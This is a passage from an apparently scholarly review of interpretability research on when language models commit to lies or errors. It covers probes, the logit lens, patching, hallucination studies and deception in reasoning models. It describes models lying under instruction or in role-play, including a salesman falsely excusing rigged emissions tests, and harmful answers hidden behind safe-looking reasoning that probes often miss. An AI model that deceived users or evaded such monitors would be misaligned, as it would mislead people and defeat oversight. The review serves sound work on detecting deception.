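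Marín points out that the model may simply be conforming to the token it has to process, rather than rejecting anything, despite the paper's title. Using an unrelated word in place of the answer would help separate these explanations, but Marín has not yet run that test. Marín also could not trace the change to any one layer. In the two models where patching worked properly, copying a single layer's hidden state from the right-answer run did not reliably restore the right answer. For the study of lying, the experiment is mainly a warning that a turn in the middle layers followed by a late preference for a false answer can occur without any intent to deceive.

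The way a hidden state changes across layers can contain information that a single layer lacks. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) used only the change in each token's hidden state from one layer to the next. They trained an LSTM, a small neural network for sequences, on these changes to tell correct from incorrect continuations. It worked better than ordinary probes on datasets it had not seen in training. Simpler measures, such as how fast or how sharply the hidden state moved, were useful on some datasets but not others.

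A classifier of this kind might also detect lies, but Damirchi and colleagues did not test that. Their labels record only whether a continuation is correct, which doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest error. The classifier also needs the complete continuation, so it does not show at which layer or token an answer went wrong.

Even correct, honest answers may not become stable until late in the model. The first version of *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) tracked the answer margin, a measure of how far the scores favour the right option, through the layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and produced 9,000 paths. The largest group was answers that were correct but unstable. According to the study's code repository, gut-puncture's *Shape of Wisdom*, an answer is stable only if its margin is at least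 0.3 in size in the last eight layers. A preference that wavers in the last quarter of the layers is therefore common in honest answers and does not by itself indicate a lie.

### What the logit lens can miss

The "Canberra" reading at the question mark is the most vivid evidence for "truth first, lie later". But "capital" and "Australia" are closely associated with "Canberra", so the word might appear there even if the model never considered it as an answer. The opposite error is also possible, because a hidden state may contain an answer in a form that the lens cannot read.

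Rana (2026), in the revised version of *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked for answers in the hidden states without using the lens. Four models answered 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of the questions that received that answer, then checked whether the hidden states of new questions with the same answer were closest to that average. In every model, the share of new questions that passed this check jumped at a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through. The answers were still readable after Rana removed the directions that correspond to the answer words, which the lens relies on. An answer may therefore be present in the middle layers even when the lens doesn't show it.

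The jump also affected what the models wrote. When Rana took a wrongly answered question and, late in the network, moved its hidden state to the average for the right answer, the model gave the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases. A random move of the same size produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. Moving the hidden state to the right answer's average before the jump almost never worked.

Rana's results pose a problem for the two-stage account. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the four models, so its jump came at layer 15 or later. Rana measured the jump at the last position of the prompt, where Huan and colleagues found that information about the lie arrives at around layer 13. If honest and lying runs keep the same schedule, the last position receives the instruction to lie before the right answer would normally become readable there. The model would then not yet have a finished "Canberra"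 at that position to replace with "Melbourne". The right answer might still be available at earlier positions, such as the question mark. No one has yet used Rana's method to follow both the true and the false answer through every position and layer.

The two-stage account is more convincing when the model has to judge a statement already in the prompt, because the model then has something to assess. True and false statements begin to separate at layer 8. Naming a false city is a different task because the model has to find its own answer.

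Lens readings also suggested in 2024 that models reach a lie later than a truth. In models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the probability of the word the model was about to write rose in later layers and stayed lower when the model lied than when it told the truth. The probabilities were also spread over more words. The tuned lens gave similar results, so the pattern did not depend on one way of reading the layers. A question about a capital has one true answer and many false ones, so a lying model has more words to divide its probability between. This could explain the pattern, so the results don't show that lying is harder for models, even though people often take longer to lie than to tell the truth. A true-or-false task would remove the difference in the number of possible answers, but the 2024 work did not include one.

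### Other models and other lies

The evidence comes mostly from models that lie when told to, and many don't. Long and colleagues measured how often seven models judged simple statements correctly under honest and deceptive instructions. The lower the second figure, the more often the model lied:

| Model | Correct when told to be honest | Correct when told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
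| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

Long and colleagues write that all these models readily follow deceptive instructions, but Mistral-7B almost always answered truthfully. Size does not explain the differences, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lied far less often than the small one. The two models they examined layer by layer were the ones that followed the deceptive instructions most often.

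Yang and colleagues found rotation in Qwen3-4B as well as in Llama, but it was noisier in OLMo-3-7B, which often failed to lie when told to. Huan and colleagues report consistent findings in Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern holds in several families of small models, provided they lie when instructed to. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the layer-by-layer evidence for larger ones is limited to the exploratory work of 2024.

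Lies that nobody explicitly asked for resemble instructed lies in some respects. Yang and colleagues gave Llama roles with a reason to lie. As a Volkswagen salesman who had to do whatever it could to make a sale, it told a customer that the company's rigged emissions test had been an accident. The truth directions rotated here too. The classifier trained on instructed lies was 68% accurate on these role-play runs, compared with 82% for one trained on role-play. The role-play classifier was 76% accurate on instructed lies, compared with 90% for the one trained on them. All four figures are well above the 33% expected from guessing, but a detector trained only on instructed lies would make many more mistakes on lies that serve a goal.

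Huan and colleagues also found some transfer. They took their steering direction from instructed lies and applied it to a model acting as a sales agent in three-round conversations with a simulated buyer. The steered agent could be more honest at a given level of sales than one given only a different personality prompt.

Neither study shows what happens when a model lies for reasons not given in the prompt. The salesman was not told to lie, but the prompt gave it a goal that lying would serve, and the hidden states may partly reflect that wording. The answers were also short. In a longer answer, a model may choose the lie many tokens before stating it, and the layers at the final position would then only carry out a choice already present in the earlier text.

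## Where along the text does the truth signal appear?

When a lying model answers in one word, it settles the answer as its layers process the prompt. In a longer reply, signs of a falsehood can also appear at different positions in the text. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "The capital of Australia is Melbourne, on the south coast." A probe can read hidden states at the end of the prompt, at the words before "Melbourne", at "Melbourne", or at the words after it.

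The model computes the hidden state at a token only once that token is in the text, and uses it to choose the next one. It therefore chooses "Melbourne" from the hidden state at "is". The hidden state at "Melbourne" comes one step later, after the model has written the false word. This limits what a reading at each position can show about commitment:

| Position | In the example | What a sign of falsehood there could mean |
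|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The last template token before the reply | The question is hard, or the prompt tells the model to lie |
| Words before the answer | "The capital of Australia is" | The false answer is forming or already settled |
| The answer | "Melbourne" | The model had settled on a falsehood, or it recognises one it has just written |
| Words after the answer | "on the south coast" | The same two possibilities, plus any effect of the later words |

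### The strength of the signal at each position

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared positions by training a separate probe at each one to predict whether a model's answer was right. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from ten datasets in their own words. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on trivia and maths:

| Position | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
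|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

In nearly all the models and datasets, the signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again towards the end. Probes did better at the last token of the answer than at its first token or the token just before the answer, so the signal is clearest when the answer is already complete.

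The signal at the end of the prompt is available early enough, but it may contain little information about the particular answer. A probe there can learn which questions a model tends to get wrong. But if the model samples a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same both times, so the probe gives both runs the same score. A probe can also detect an instruction to lie in the prompt, but Yang and colleagues found that the instruction leaves similar traces when the model tells the truth anyway.

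Readings taken between the prompt and the answer are better evidence of commitment, because the model cannot be reacting to an answer it hasn't written. Boppana and colleagues obtained such readings from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (120 billion). On easy questions, their probes detected the answer before another model could tell it from the text, so they were probably not just picking up an answer the reasoning had already mentioned. On hard science questions, the models' preferences formed more gradually. The models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted sharply.

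The model's uncertainty just before it answers also helps predict whether the answer will be right. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours one. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy was highest at the first answer token. Entropy at that token predicted whether a trivia answer would be right nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, and much better than entropy at the second or third token. Across 16 models, first-token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85 on English questions. The model computes these probabilities before it picks the token, so the signal comes before the error. It may be of little use for detecting lies, though, because a model firmly instructed to lie can be quite certain of its false answer.

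### Recognising a falsehood after writing it

A language model might produce a falsehood without any earlier sign of it, then process the finished statement as false. A probe that reads the answer token would detect the falsehood whether or not there was an earlier sign.

Marín's experiment shows that a truth signal can appear at the answer even when the model has not already committed to that answer. Marín inserted answers that the models had not chosen, and probes could still distinguish runs with right answers from runs with wrong ones. In the three Llama models, the best probe accuracy was 74% to 85% and rose with model size.

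When a model writes its own answer, recognition is harder to separate from commitment. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined where a probe's evidence comes from in that case. They trained probes to flag wrong answers from 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. They also identified the words that carry each question's core meaning, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?"

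They then used attention knockout, blocking all later positions from attending to those core words in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They classed a case as question-anchored if this reversed the probe's prediction, meaning that the prediction depended on information from the question, and as answer-anchored if the prediction stayed the same.

This sorting guarantees that the two groups respond differently to knockout, so the difference alone cannot establish two mechanisms. But blocking randomly chosen question words had much less effect, which suggests that the core words in particular matter. Luo and colleagues also had earlier evidence of a split, because their estimates of how much the flow of attention from the question contributed to each verdict formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher.

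In a second test, called token patching, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of another question, leaving the answer unchanged. "Columbia" might then follow a question about the capital of a different state. The probe's prediction changed much more often in the question-anchored group. In a third test, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. Predictions in the answer-anchored group barely changed, so the answer text must have been enough to produce them. All three tests interfere with information from the question, so we should expect some agreement between them.

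Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored cases were more common for well-known subjects, where the models were also more accurate. Answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure facts. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, the probe may be responding to features of the answer that usually accompany guesses.

If a probe's verdict stays the same without the question, it can't show when the model settled on its answer to that question. A question-anchored verdict doesn't prove prior commitment to a falsehood either. In the patching test, the researchers kept an originally correct answer fixed and changed the question. The probe could then flag the answer as false even though the model had never decided to answer the new question wrongly, so the probe must have been detecting a mismatch between the question and the answer.

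Luo and colleagues also read hidden states at the token just before the answer and report the same split there. Because this token precedes the answer, an "answer-anchored" signal there can't be a reaction to the answer. It must come from the opening words of the response or from parts of the question the researchers left unblocked. This position is the most relevant to commitment, but the study covers factual errors, so it doesn't show what a probe would find there before a lie.

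A probe may also be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. False answers based on misleading associations looked much like correct ones, while false answers with no basis in stored knowledge were easier to detect. "Melbourne" is closely associated with Australia, so a probe that responds to recall might miss the falsehood.

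Researchers could separate recognizing a falsehood from committing to it by comparing a falsehood the model chose with the same falsehood inserted by someone else. If the signal at the answer were equally strong in both cases, reading the word would be enough to explain it. Neither experiment makes this comparison, because Marín's covers only inserted answers and Luo and colleagues' covers only answers the models wrote.

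### Why probe scores jump from word to word

A probe that classifies whole statements well can still give erratic scores to individual words, partly because researchers often train it on one vector per statement, either the average over all its tokens or the hidden state at the last one. The probe therefore never learns what score to give a word in the middle. Labelling every token of a false statement as false doesn't solve this, because words like "The capital of France is" can begin a true sentence or a false one and would get both labels.

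The scores might instead be accurate, if the model represents deception throughout a dishonest reply. Scores from probes trained on different examples of deception should then rise and fall at the same words. In published examples, a probe trained on role-play and one trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions gave different patterns, which suggests that the patterns come at least partly from the probes.

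In April 2025, a small experiment tested a probe trained on labels for individual tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote questions with true and false answers, and a second Claude model marked the tokens that made each false answer false. In "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London," it marked only "London". After filtering, about 100 labelled examples remained. The probe read layer 12 of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

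On new examples of the same kind, the probe usually gave high scores to the false words and low scores to the rest. It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averages, although the two used different splits of the data. It had trouble with names that span several tokens, sometimes reacted to harmless numbers, and worked less well on statements that weren't answers to questions.

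This method can show a monitor which word to question, but it doesn't show when a model committed to the falsehood. Qwen didn't write the sentences, so it could not have committed to "London". The probe was detecting a false word that the model had just read. Some falsehoods also can't be traced to a particular word until later words appear. In "The human heart has two chambers", the number is wrong only once "chambers" follows it.

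Probes trained on prepared statements may also do worse on a model's own writing. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* argues that much of the evidence for truth signals comes from unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits how well the findings apply to text a model generates.

### The step from the prompt to the answer

Another exploratory project looked at how the hidden state changes as Llama-3.1-8B begins its answer. It defined the change as:

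change = hidden state at the first answer token − hidden state at the last prompt token

The subtraction was meant to remove what the model had stored while reading the question. The researcher then measured how far the change went along a truth direction that a classifier had learned from the first three generated tokens. At layer 15, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

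The researcher kept the 2,559 responses that began directly with the answer and discarded those such as "Well, the capital of France is Paris", whose filler first token would have distorted the comparison. This lines up the measurements, but it also removes every response with words before the answer, where an early commitment would be easiest to see.

The project's two write-ups give opposite signs for right and wrong answers. In one, 91.9% of right answers have negative values and 96.8% of wrong answers have positive ones. The other reports −91.9% for errors and +96.8% for facts. The sign is arbitrary, since it depends on which group the researcher codes as 1. But the percentages are also swapped, so it is unclear whether the method was better at placing right answers or wrong ones. In both write-ups, the two groups mostly fall on opposite sides of zero.

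The AUROC is more reliable than the percentages. It was also 0.95 in cross-validation, where the researcher repeatedly tested the classifier on data left out of its training. It stayed above 0.89 when an entire question set was left out. The reported effect size, a difference of 2.27 standard deviations between the groups, is probably inflated. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure produced an average difference of 0.85, when it should have been close to zero.

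One write-up also estimates that a detector could catch 45% of errors by flagging 24% of responses, with 83% of its flags correct. These figures can't come from the same test as the sign percentages, because if either version of those percentages were right, checking the sign alone would catch over 90% of errors, with at least 90% of flags correct.

Both write-ups present the change as the moment the model commits to a fact. However, the model chooses its first answer token from the hidden states at the last prompt token, and the hidden state at the answer token already includes that choice. The AUROC of 0.95 could therefore come largely from the model recognizing whether the token it has already chosen is correct.

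An earlier attempt in the same project used only hidden states from the prompt and got an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. The researcher concluded that the model had not yet committed, but the prompt already determined the first token of each answer, because decoding was greedy and the answers began immediately after the prompt. The probe failed to find evidence of whether that token would be right. Orgad and colleagues' probes got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question, which suggests that such evidence exists in similar models.

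### Following a probe through a whole response

A probe trajectory contains more information than its highest or last score. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied trajectories in seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that reason in writing before they respond. They tried to predict whether the final response would be harmful and, separately, whether the answer to a maths problem would be wrong. They did not test lies and left deception to future work.

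When their probe read one token at a time, its score moved by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pooling, which combines the readings so far, made the trajectory much steadier. Average pooling takes their mean, while max pooling keeps the highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal vector. With made-up values for one dimension, the methods work like this:

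| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average so far | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Maximum so far | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The probe's final score can fall even though the maximum in each dimension cannot, because a high value in some dimensions counts as evidence against harm.

For harmful responses, the mean AUROC was 0.720 with the last token alone, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.925 with max pooling. An earlier abstract by Chrabąszcz and colleagues had reported that average pooling performed close to chance and that only max pooling worked. In the revised results, pooling instead of using the last token alone made much more difference than the choice of pooling method, although max pooling separated the scores of harmful and harmless responses more widely.

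Pooling affects when the truth signal appears as well as how accurate it is. After 1,000 tokens, a new token has a weight of only a thousandth in the average, so an average-pooled score responds slowly to a late change. Max pooling responds immediately to a new peak, but it also keeps old peaks that may no longer reflect the model's internal state. A steady pooled score is therefore weak evidence that this state has stopped changing.

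Chrabąszcz and colleagues next trained a classifier on features of each trajectory, such as its trend, its volatility and its final level. The classifier helped most where the ordinary probe was weak. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data for harmful responses. In the 34 where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the trajectory features raised AUROC by an average of 0.217.

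In one of the weakest cases, a Gemma model's probe had an AUROC of 0.307 on a new dataset, so it usually ranked harmful responses below harmless ones. A trajectory classifier trained on that dataset reached 0.933, but it could have gained much of this by learning to reverse the probe's scores, which alone would give 0.693. A classifier trained only on the original dataset still reached 0.802, so the shape of the trajectory seems to have added information.

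Harmful responses were easiest to predict from where the score ended up, and predictions improved as the model wrote more of its reasoning. Wrong maths answers were easiest to predict from how much the score fluctuated, for instance how often it crossed its own average, and about 5% of the reasoning was enough to reach nearly the best accuracy.

That early maths signal doesn't show that the model had already made its mistake. Sun, Dong and colleagues found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths in the early steps and diverged only late. The two findings are compatible if the early signal reflects how hard the problem is and the later divergence reflects the error itself. Averaging can also hide when the signal changes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' plots stretch all reasoning texts to the same length, which blurs sudden changes unless the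 trajectories are also aligned to a shared event, as neuroscientists do with brain recordings.

In the cases closest to deception, the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful, or the reverse. These mismatches made up 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ordinary pooled probe and the trajectory classifier each detected only about 40% of the harmful responses that followed safe-looking reasoning. The classifier did slightly better, but there were too few cases to tell whether the difference was real.

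## When is an honest error decided?

No instruction or goal pushes a model towards an honest error. The model may never have learned the right answer, in which case the question alone could determine that its answer will be false. Or the model may give substantial probability to both a true and a false answer, so that the outcome depends on which token it samples. Asking the same question many times helps to distinguish these cases.

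### One prompt, two answers

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and sampled 20 completions of each at a temperature of 0.7. A program searched each completion for expected words and classed it as true, false or neither. The prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to Naypyidaw, the right answer, three times, and to Yangon, the former capital, 17 times. Akarlar calls a prompt "bifurcating" if it produces at least two true and two false completions. Akarlar's full list of results contains 27 of them:

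| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Bifurcating | False all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| False statement in the prompt | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Invented person, place or thing | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain of facts | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Eight of the nine prompts that always produced a falsehood were about something invented, such as the "Treaty of Borgovia". By the resampling measure, these errors were settled before the model wrote anything, though 20 samples can't rule out occasional true continuations. If 14% of all continuations were true, all 20 samples would still be false about one time in 20.

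A bifurcating prompt doesn't settle the answer, because the same prompt leads to a true answer in some runs and a false one in others. To find where the runs diverge, Akarlar averaged the next-token probabilities separately over six true runs and six false runs, then measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was zero before the first generated token. It jumped immediately after that token in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, and one token later in the other two, which were arithmetic prompts. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a hallucination at the first token.

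The KL divergence is zero while the two texts match, because the same text always gives the same probabilities. The jump is almost as predictable, because once one run contains the start of "Naypyidaw" and another the start of "Yangon", the model has to complete different names. The KL divergence therefore shows when the texts start to differ, which may not be when the answer is settled. In one of Akarlar's examples, the prompt is "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and the true and false completions both begin with "it", so those two runs diverge only after the first token. Fixing the first token and resampling from there would show whether the other answer was still possible, but Akarlar resampled only from the prompt.

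### Derailing a true run and repairing a false one

Akarlar also used activation patching on eight bifurcating prompts, with three trials per prompt. At the first generated token, Akarlar copied one layer's hidden state from a false run into a true run of the same prompt, or the reverse, and let the model continue. At the most effective layer for each direction, a false run's hidden state turned a true run false in 87.5% of trials, while a true run's hidden state corrected a false run in 33.3%. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

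A simpler explanation is that false answers were already more likely. Resampling without any patch gave a true answer only 10.4% of the time, so a patch that merely disrupted a run would usually lead to an answer that wasn't true. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with this 10.4%, but the relevant baseline is how often a true run turns false after a neutral disturbance, such as patching in a hidden state from another true run. Akarlar ran such controls only for repairs. Across all 27 bifurcating prompts, 55% of ordinary samples were false, about the same as the 54.2% corruption rate at the least effective layer.

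The headline figures are also probably too high, because each is the best of 28 layers with only 24 trials per layer. For the same setting, layer 20 at the first generated token, the paper reports corruption of 87.5% in one place and 58.3% in another, and repair figures ranging from 12.5% to 33.3%. The variation in the repair figures also weakens Akarlar's claim that repair takes sustained intervention, because patching four tokens in a row repaired 33.3% of false runs, no better than the highest figure for patching one.

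The low repair rate is more informative than the asymmetry. The matching true state helped somewhat, since hidden states from a different prompt or another false run led to a true answer in 12.5% of trials, but most false runs stayed false. Rana's late-layer intervention, made before the first answer token rather than after it as in Akarlar, usually restored the right answer. The models and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that an error becomes much harder to undo once its first token is in the text, perhaps because the model keeps attending to that token even after one hidden state is changed.

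A repair may also fail because the copied state doesn't fit its new context. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes this problem in web-browsing agents. After the researchers removed an agent's first action, the agent chose the same next action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the two runs soon reached such different pages that swapping their hidden states made little sense.

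Results from one small model are enough to show that a single prompt can lead to both a true and a false answer, but not how common this is in other models. Akarlar notes that larger and instruction-tuned models may behave differently.

### When the right answer has more probability and loses

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability the right answer has when a model picks a wrong one. They gave Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters 3,000 trivia questions each and used greedy decoding. Because an answer can have several names, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted one:

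probability of the right answer = sum of P(token) over all first tokens of its accepted wordings

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral:

| First token | Probability | Begins |
|---|---|---|
| "Mos" | 0.312 | A wrong answer |
| "Saint" | 0.244 | The right answer |
| "C" | 0.131 | The right answer |
| "St" | 0.115 | The right answer |

The three tokens that begin a correct answer have a total probability of 0.490, compared with 0.312 for "Mos". Greedy decoding still picks "Mos" because it selects the single most probable token. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would begin a correct answer about half the time. Whether the error is certain or avoidable therefore depends on the decoding method, even though the hidden states before the first token are the same. A log-odds score that adds up the probabilities of the different wordings, as Zhang and colleagues' does, would favour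 the correct answer until "Mos" appeared.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a "commitment failure" if the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 by this measure. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, commitment failures made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest models, 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Their number also rose, from 401 in the smallest Llama to 780 in the largest, although the largest made fewer errors overall.

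These figures overstate how often the models held the right answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer and the models went wrong later, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" may come entirely from other people called Adam. The models lost the right answer at the first token in only 2.9% to 10.2% of all hallucinations.

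Even those cases seldom resemble the cathedral example. In every instruction-tuned model, the wrong token in a typical first-token failure had more probability than all the right wordings combined, by a median ratio of 1.13 in the smallest models and 1.65 in Qwen2.5-72B. In Qwen2.5-72B, a single wording usually held nearly all of the right answer's probability. Yeom and colleagues fixed only 1.8% of that model's first-token failures by combining the wordings before choosing, and 2.4% in the largest Llama, so splitting probability over wordings seldom causes these errors in large instruction-tuned models.

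Instruction tuning makes models more confident in these errors. In first-token failures, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.30 in most untuned ones. Tuning had less effect on the share of hallucinations that were commitment failures, which was 42% in the untuned Qwen2.5-72B and 41% in the tuned version.

Some errors appear only several tokens into a name. In the largest tuned models, 77% to 83% of answers that began correctly and then went wrong matched the right answer for the first two tokens. A model might write "George Washington Carver" when the answer was "George Washington". Yeom and colleagues found that the second token was almost certain in such cases, and inferred that the model had committed to the whole phrase at the first token. But "Washington" would be a likely second token whether or not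 "Carver" followed. Resampling after "George Washington" would test their inference directly.

The paper's evidence on longer answers is inconsistent. When Qwen3.5-9B answered wrongly in full sentences, the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the point where the answer appeared, according to the main text, but an appendix lists the right answer's probability as close to zero throughout.

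### How deep in the network a false word settles

True words may become likely at earlier layers than false ones. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) studied three 7-billion-parameter models that describe images. They compared words for objects in the picture with words for objects the model had made up. For each word, they took the tokens that the last layer ranked highest, for instance the top 40, and used the logit lens to measure the total probability earlier layers gave that group. Between about layers 20 and 30, the group had more probability when the object was in the picture.

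This measure shows the layer at which the final set of candidates appears, but not the layer at which one of them is selected. The gap might also reflect how familiar the objects are, if common objects are both easier to describe correctly and readable at earlier layers. The 2024 logit-lens work found that lies also gained probability later than truths, so late settling isn't specific to honest errors.

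Other evidence suggests that some layers push the model toward the false answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in four of five models, the layers that raised the right answer's score when the model was correct lowered it when the model hallucinated. This resembles a reversal, although Yang and colleagues found that the truth direction rotated much less in hallucination than in lying. Both findings can be right, because a layer's effect on the score is a different quantity from the angle between two truth directions.

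### Early and late errors in reasoning

When a model reasons at length, it may settle on a wrong approach early or stay uncertain until the end. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for both patterns in maths, science and coding problems. They measured the model's uncertainty up to six cut-off points in its reasoning, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and trained a classifier to predict from each portion whether the final answer would be wrong. They call the pattern "committed failure" if an early portion predicts failure better than the whole text does, and "persistent uncertainty" if the whole text predicts it best.

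Committed failure appeared in 14 of 23 combinations of model and task, and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. For Gemma4-31B on coding problems, the classifier scored 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the whole text, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the score rose from 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the whole text.

The evidence for committed failure is weaker than these examples suggest. Across the 14 combinations, the best early portion improved the score by a pooled average of only 0.013. Thoria and colleagues cite as support that an early portion gave the best score in all 14, but they had classed these combinations as committed for that reason. An early peak may also arise because routine text later in the reasoning dilutes the average uncertainty. The labels apply to whole combinations, so a "committed" one may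 contain individual errors of both kinds.

The distinction still matters for detection. A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This can expose an error that depends on a random draw, but if the model settles on the same wrong approach each time, the answers will agree and the wrong answer will look reliable.

### After the first false claim

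In a long answer, an early error can affect later claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in long answers from Qwen3 models against the web. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was also unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance was about 50% after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. The ratio between these two chances rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Some answers may contain a run of difficult facts, so this doesn't prove that one error causes the next.

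The model's uncertainty is a weaker sign of these later errors. Chakrabarti found that entropy rose at the start of the first unsupported claim, then fell halfway back within one token. The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. A detector that compares the meanings of repeated samples also scored unsupported claims 28% to 34% lower when they followed another unsupported claim than when they came first in a run.

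Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether an early error causes a model to make later errors it would otherwise have avoided. They took 111 wrong answers, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one and let the model continue. The share with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the correctness of the new fact doesn't explain the improvement. When asked for the fact by itself, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. The questions were about obscure facts, and the first error usually came from missing knowledge.

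### Before, at or after the first answer token?

Hidden states contain information about the risk of error before the model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on the question alone in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, including on sets of factual questions that they had not seen in training. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines what such a probe can hope to predict:

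risk of error = sum of P(answer | prompt) over all wrong answers

For the Myanmar prompt, Akarlar's samples put this risk at 17/20, or 0.85, whichever city the model names on a given run.

Such probes may also rely on the kind of question. Across all prompts, the predictions of Akarlar's probe had a correlation of 0.776 with each prompt's share of false answers, but there was no significant correlation within any of the three largest groups of prompts. The probe mostly distinguished invented things from real ones. Prediction is even harder when the model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of only 0.64 in that setting, although a small neural network reached 0.76.

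*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) reports that measures of a model's uncertainty detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC near 0.8, but did little better than chance on the tokens after it. This is consistent with the first token determining which of several possible answers the model gives, and the later tokens mostly completing that answer.

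An honest error can therefore be decided at any of the three points. If the model has no true answer to give, the prompt largely determines that the answer will be false, though not necessarily which falsehood. If a true and a false answer both have substantial probability, sampling decides between them at the first token where they differ. This is often the first answer token, but it comes later for "George Washington Carver". Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines even these errors, although the right answer also had substantial probability.

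## When does a reasoning model settle on deceiving?

Reasoning models often write dozens of sentences of reasoning before they answer, so the choice between honesty and deception can stay open for many sentences. Merrill and Srivastava looked for the sentence where the model settles on one. They used counterfactual localization, which resamples 50 continuations from the ends of many sentences to plot the deception rate over the course of the reasoning. If the rate jumps from one sentence to the next, they call the second sentence a commitment juncture.

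### Five settings that reward deception

Merrill and Srivastava tested gpt-oss-20b and three smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each model played roles in which deceiving someone could pay off. The software that runs each setting has all the facts, so it can label the outcome by a fixed rule, without a human judge:

| Setting | The model's role | What counts as deception |
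|---|---|---|
| Bluff | A card player who wins by getting rid of every card | Playing a face-down card that doesn't match the rank claimed |
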